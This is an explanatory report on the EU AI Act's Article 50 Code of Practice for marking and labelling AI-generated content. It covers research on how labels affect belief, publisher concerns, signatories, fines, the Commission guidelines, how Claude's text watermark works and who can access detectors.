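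Participants who saw labels rejected 84.9% of false claims illustrated by AI images, compared with 82.1% in the group without labels. But they were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true from false.

A German experiment found a similar effect on unlabelled images. In April 2025, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (*Implied Authenticity Effect?*) showed 877 Instagram users twelve posts, half of them with AI images, and asked whether the events had really happened. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images had labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, an "AI-generated" label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by about 0.09. Seeing labels raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth of the size of that drop.

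That side effect may be harmless, since it was clearest for genuine photographs, where greater belief is justified, and too small to be statistically significant for unlabelled AI images. But even a small increase in belief could matter, because many deepfakes go unlabelled. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) found a platform-applied label on only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified in posts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube.

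A clear warning also does not fully cancel a deepfake's influence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed participants a deepfake of a fictional local official admitting to a bribe, then asked whether the official was guilty, on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). In their second experiment, people who received no warning averaged 2.14, and those told beforehand that this video was a deepfake averaged 0.62. A control group that could not hear the confession averaged −0.29.

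The warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the video's effect. Each of these groups had fewer than 50 people, and because the official was fictional, some participants may have treated the video as part of the story they were meant to judge. Still, the warning was far more explicit than a two-letter label in a corner, since it was a full sentence followed by an explanation of deepfakes.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that in a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of UK adults, labels lowered the perceived accuracy of texts, with no significant difference between one-sided and balanced ones. A text that seems less accurate may still be as persuasive, however. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* describes a study by Gallegos and colleagues in which labelling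 messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

The difference between being AI-generated and being untrustworthy matters less for deepfakes than for text. A deepfake falsely appears authentic by definition, so a viewer who doubts that the scene took place is usually right. But an AI-written article can be accurate, and a reader who rejects it because of the label misses true information.

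### What publishers and creators object to

Publishers fear this reaction. The Dutch technology news site IO+ complains that readers dismiss its articles as "AI slop" as soon as it mentions AI, although a human always reviews them. Articles reviewed in this way are normally exempt from labelling, so IO+ overstates the problem when it describes a choice between obeying the law and keeping readers' trust. But publishers that want to be open about AI anyway do risk losing that trust.

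The icons do not suit such publishers well. According to the legal blog PayTechLaw, the "GENERATED" icon is for content with no human-made elements or human editorial control, apart from the prompt, and the "MODIFIED" icon is for human work that AI has changed. Neither fits an article that AI drafted and an editor checked, so the publisher is left with the basic icon and any explanation it adds.

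AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, had raised this problem in a submission to the labelling group. It argued that generic labels lead readers to assume that no human supervised the content, and can make all synthetic content look deceptive. In an accompanying paper, AlgoSoc proposed a quality label that would show how a publisher had used AI and what safeguards it had applied. Under the final text, signatories can explain what AI changed, and the planned interactive icon may show more, but there is no standard sign for human review.

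Creators have a commercial reason to avoid labels, since some studies reviewed by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that engagement can fall when a post has one. The artistic regime partly addresses this concern by keeping the label off the work itself, but it does not help an influencer or advertiser whose realistic AI video is not evidently creative or fictional.

Media organisations won more concessions on procedure than on labelling. They can use their existing procedures to check labels too, and can fit the icon into their existing disclosure practices. Industries can also agree on their own detailed practices if they publish them and stay within the Code. But the final text gives news organisations no general exemption for deepfakes. A broadcaster that shows a realistic AI reconstruction of a crime on the news must label it, however carefully its editors have checked the facts.

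## Signing and applying the Code, July to December 2026

When the Code came out in June, the Commission and the AI Board still had to assess whether following it was enough to meet Article 50. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* explains that early signatures were conditional on a positive result. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July and the Board followed on 9 July. Both used the old procedure because, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Digital Omnibus entered into force only on 27 July. An assessment under the new procedure has the same legal effect.

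### What a signature is worth

A signatory can rely on the Code throughout the EU, whichever authority supervises it. The European Commission promises in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) that supervisors will concentrate on whether signatories have carried out the Code's measures. Authorities may also count those measures in a company's favour when they set a fine.

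Signing the Code gives only partial protection. Reed Smith quotes the official wording that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) warns clients that signing is not a safe harbour, since national authorities can still investigate what a signatory does.

Organisations can sign Section 1, Section 2 or both, but cannot pick individual commitments within a section. They can withdraw by sending a letter from a senior executive, but then lose the benefits of signing.

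A company can refuse to sign the Code without breaching the Act, but it must then show by other adequate means that it complies. The European Commission expects it to explain how its measures do so, for instance in a "gap analysis" that compares them with those in the Code. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to test its marks.

The Code therefore serves as a benchmark even for companies that reject it. A provider may legally use a single marking technique if it passes all four quality tests. But the Commission and the Board have both concluded that no single technique currently passes all four, according to Faegre Drinker, so a provider using only one would find it hard to show that it complies.

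### Supervisors and fines

National market surveillance authorities do most of the supervision. The AI Office covers some of the largest systems, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates its exclusive competence and enforcement powers from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out the division of work:

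| Supervisor | Responsible for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, and systems integrated into very large online platforms or search engines | Anthropic's Claude chatbot |
| National authority | Most other providers and deployers | A start-up whose writing tool runs on another company's model, or a news website |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | AI systems used by EU institutions and bodies | The European Court of Auditors, which has signed Section 2 |

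The AI Office handles labelling only when the same company makes the model, makes the system and uses the system. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to an authority.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €120,000. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the lower limit also applies to "small mid-caps", the next size up, when they break the marking rule. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000.

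### What the guidelines settle

The Code describes how to mark and label content, and the Commission's guidelines cover what needs marking or labelling. The Commission published the guidelines on 20 July, less than two weeks before Article 50 took effect. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed their adoption, and so their formal application, until all the translations were ready. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, offers the translated versions and describes the guidelines as adopted.

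For editing tools, the main question is whether AI has changed the meaning, style or intent of existing content. The European Commission gives many examples:

| Content | No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Correcting grammar, light polishing, translating | Summarising, or rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Images | Removing red-eye, blurring faces, colouring a black-and-white photograph | Replacing a face, changing a person's skin colour or body shape |
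| Audio | Removing noise for clarity, transcribing a conversation | Generating realistic speech in a particular person's voice |
| Video | Rescaling, limited stabilisation, automatic transitions | Generating realistic footage of events that never happened |

Two of these examples, translations and colourised photographs, still needed a mark in the draft of May 2026, according to the law firm Covington. The case for exempting translations is that the message should stay the same, although the AI chooses every word. Colourising is harder to defend as standard editing, because the software has to guess colours that the photograph never recorded.

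The exemption applies to individual outputs rather than whole products. A chatbot that corrects the commas in a letter does not have to mark the result, but it must mark a summary if the user then asks for one.

The Commission also confirmed that source code, including comments integral to it, needs no mark. This removes most of the industry's worry that watermarks would break programs. Captions, single words, messages between machines and an AI agent's intermediate reasoning steps are also outside the duty. Companies can leave technical output unmarked if only a limited, predefined group of professionals inside the organisations concerned will see it and safeguards keep it there.

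The Commission interprets "deepfake" broadly. The Act refers to "existing" people, places and events, but the guidelines include anything that could plausibly exist. Reed Smith gives the example of a photorealistic portrait of an invented person. An elephant driving a car is not a deepfake, because nobody would take it for real. In advertising, a product in front of an AI-generated background needs no label, but an AI image needs one if it makes the product look better than it is. Reed Smith expects advertisers to have very little room to use the lighter rules for creative work.

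The broad reading fits the aim of preventing deception, since an invented witness can mislead people just as a copy of a real one can. But it stretches the word "existing" far beyond its ordinary meaning, and a court could reject it.

The European Commission was stricter about text that needs no label because an editor has reviewed it. The Code asks only for "adequate" review, but the Commission now explains that a person with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text, or a responsible editor must have real power to change or reject it. A spelling check does not count. Authorities now have a test to apply, but still no record of who reviewed each article.

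### A staggered start

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers of generative systems placed on the EU market before that date until 2 December to meet the marking and detection duty. The Official Journal of the European Union published the regulation on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline. Providers of new systems had to comply from 2 August, as did deployers who publish deepfakes or AI-written text on matters of public interest.

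The cut-off for older content depends on the medium. Nobody has to label a deepfake video generated before 2 August, even if it is still online. For text, the date of publication counts, so an article written by AI in July and published in September needs a label unless an editor has reviewed it and taken responsibility for it.

### Who signed

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission counted 266 on 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed Section 1 and 219 had signed Section 2, so 56 had signed both.

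The Section 1 signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as the image and video companies Black Forest Labs and Synthesia. The last two took part in the industry roundtable that criticised compulsory watermarks in May. Many smaller signatories sell recruitment, translation or training software.

Section 2's signatories are more varied. Lufthansa, Bulgari, the energy company Iberdrola and the National Bank of Romania have signed, along with local offices of the advertising networks McCann and Universal Media. The news publishers are mainly Greek and Lithuanian, such as Dimokratia.gr and Delfi. None of the EU's large public broadcasters or the big international news agencies have signed. They may see little to gain, because editorial review already exempts most of their text.

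Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Midjourney, TikTok and xAI have not signed either section. This does not show that they fail to mark or label content, but they will have to prove compliance in their own way.

Meta signed the Code after refusing to sign the 2025 GPAI Code. xAI, which had accepted only the GPAI Code's chapter on safety and security, did not sign. Meta's decision does not necessarily mean it has changed its view of EU regulation, since marking output is closer to what the company already does than the GPAI Code's duties on copyright and safety.

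### Google's and Meta's reservations

In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Reinisch, Meta's head of public policy for Europe, similarly presents the signature as a continuation of earlier work. Meta announced its work on identifying AI content in February 2024 and is a member of C2PA, the industry body for signed metadata. It has also released a research demo that helps people check whether an image came from its AI.

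Google gave similar reasons for signing. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026), who heads Google's relations with the EU institutions, links the decision to the company's support for C2PA and to SynthID, its family of watermarks. But Massin also argues that more rules could harm competitiveness while the technology is still developing.

Both companies warn that too many overlapping labels could confuse people. The concern is reasonable, but it applies mainly to the visible notices in Section 2, which neither company has signed. The marks in Section 1 are hidden from readers unless a platform or another tool turns them into a label.

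Google has an interest in how the marking rules develop because other companies are adopting its watermark, SynthID. Massin lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in spreading it. Of these five, only OpenAI has signed the Code.

### How Claude's text watermark works

Anthropic has published one of the fullest accounts of how a signatory marks text. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

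A language model often has several good candidates for the next word, such as "overcast" and "grey" after "The weather today was cold and". Normally a random number determines the choice, but with the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether the sequence of words fits the key better than expected by chance. Facts, short passages and code carry a weaker signal than a long essay because they leave the model less choice.

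Anthropic also attaches signed C2PA metadata to supported files, such as PNG and JPEG images. It does not describe a watermark in the images, although Section 1 normally requires both metadata and a watermark.

The text watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* shows that by early December the company had extended the watermark to older models, and that it also applies when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how freely the model chooses words.

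### The complaint about worse writing

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Euractiv article on the criticism that the announcement drew in August. Critics argued that a watermark influences a model's choice of words and must therefore make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who chaired the Code's working group on marking, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. She said the chairs had therefore discussed a minimum length with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Dino Pedreschi, one of the group's vice-chairs, agreed with her, and a Commission spokesperson also rejected the complaint.

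The critics' argument applies to watermarks such as the 2023 green-list method, which makes certain words more likely. Anthropic's method changes only the source of the randomness used to choose words. If "grey" had a 40% chance without the watermark, it still has a 40% chance with it across different contexts, and the watermark does not push the model toward odd synonyms.

The available tests support this. Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Anthropic reports the same from internal tests. All this evidence comes from companies that use the technique, but the way it works gives good reason to believe them. Preserving quality does make detection weaker, as the tests by Nemecek and colleagues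 showed.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that press officers who ask Claude to clean up, translate or format a press release they wrote themselves could end up with an AI mark on it. The risk is small for proofreading. Anthropic explains that the watermark can attach only to words that Claude chooses, and a few corrected commas may leave too little to detect.

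When Claude translates a text, it chooses every word, so the whole translation carries the mark. The Commission's guidelines do not require Anthropic to mark translations. A positive result cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. An employer or teacher who treated the mark as proof of AI authorship could wrongly accuse someone who had only used Claude to translate their own essay.

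### Who can check the marks

Anyone can use Anthropic's free tool to look for Claude's metadata in a file. The detector for Claude's text watermark was still in "private preview" in early December. Anthropic offers it to regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to selected companies that need to check their own output. It plans to widen access.

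The Code allows this restriction for free-form text, but that is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's guidelines, which require providers to make detection available to people who may be exposed to the content. Article 50(5) also requires that people be informed by the time of "first exposure". For hidden marks, the Commission interprets this as the moment when a person decides to check the content and opens the detector. Under that interpretation, a reader who is not allowed to use the detector never reaches first exposure.

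Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency", meaning that a provider can fully comply with the rule while someone who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The criticism is strongest for text. For images, platforms could read the marks and show a notice. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge argues that providers will need to work with platforms to do this, according to Uuk's summary of a POLITICO article. The Commission can only encourage platforms to preserve the marks.

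The Code also gives providers until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. Anthropic and Google use related text watermarks, but each has its own key, so a detector for one cannot recognise the other's text. Despite the spread of SynthID, they still need some link between their systems. In the longer term, the European Commission wants a standard detector that works for every provider and ideally runs on the user's device. That will be difficult for watermarks that depend on a secret key, because a key stored on millions of devices would not stay secret for long.

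The Commission planned to launch two task forces for signatories in September 2026. They would share good practice, report on how the measures work and improve the technology.

### Practice and enforcement

In 2025, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38% and adequate deepfake labelling in 18%. Article 50 did not yet apply, so these figures are a baseline rather than a measure of compliance. Repeating the audit after 2 December would show whether the law has changed what generators do.

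Enforcement of the marking duty had barely begun by early December, since authorities could not hold older systems to it until 2 December. In Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026), experts interviewed before the August start warned that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could undermine it. Faegre Drinker expects the strictness of early enforcement to depend on each authority's approach, especially for text, where robust marks remain scarce. Neither the Code nor the guidelines set a limit on missed texts, so a national authority that wants to act against a weak text watermark will have to set its own.
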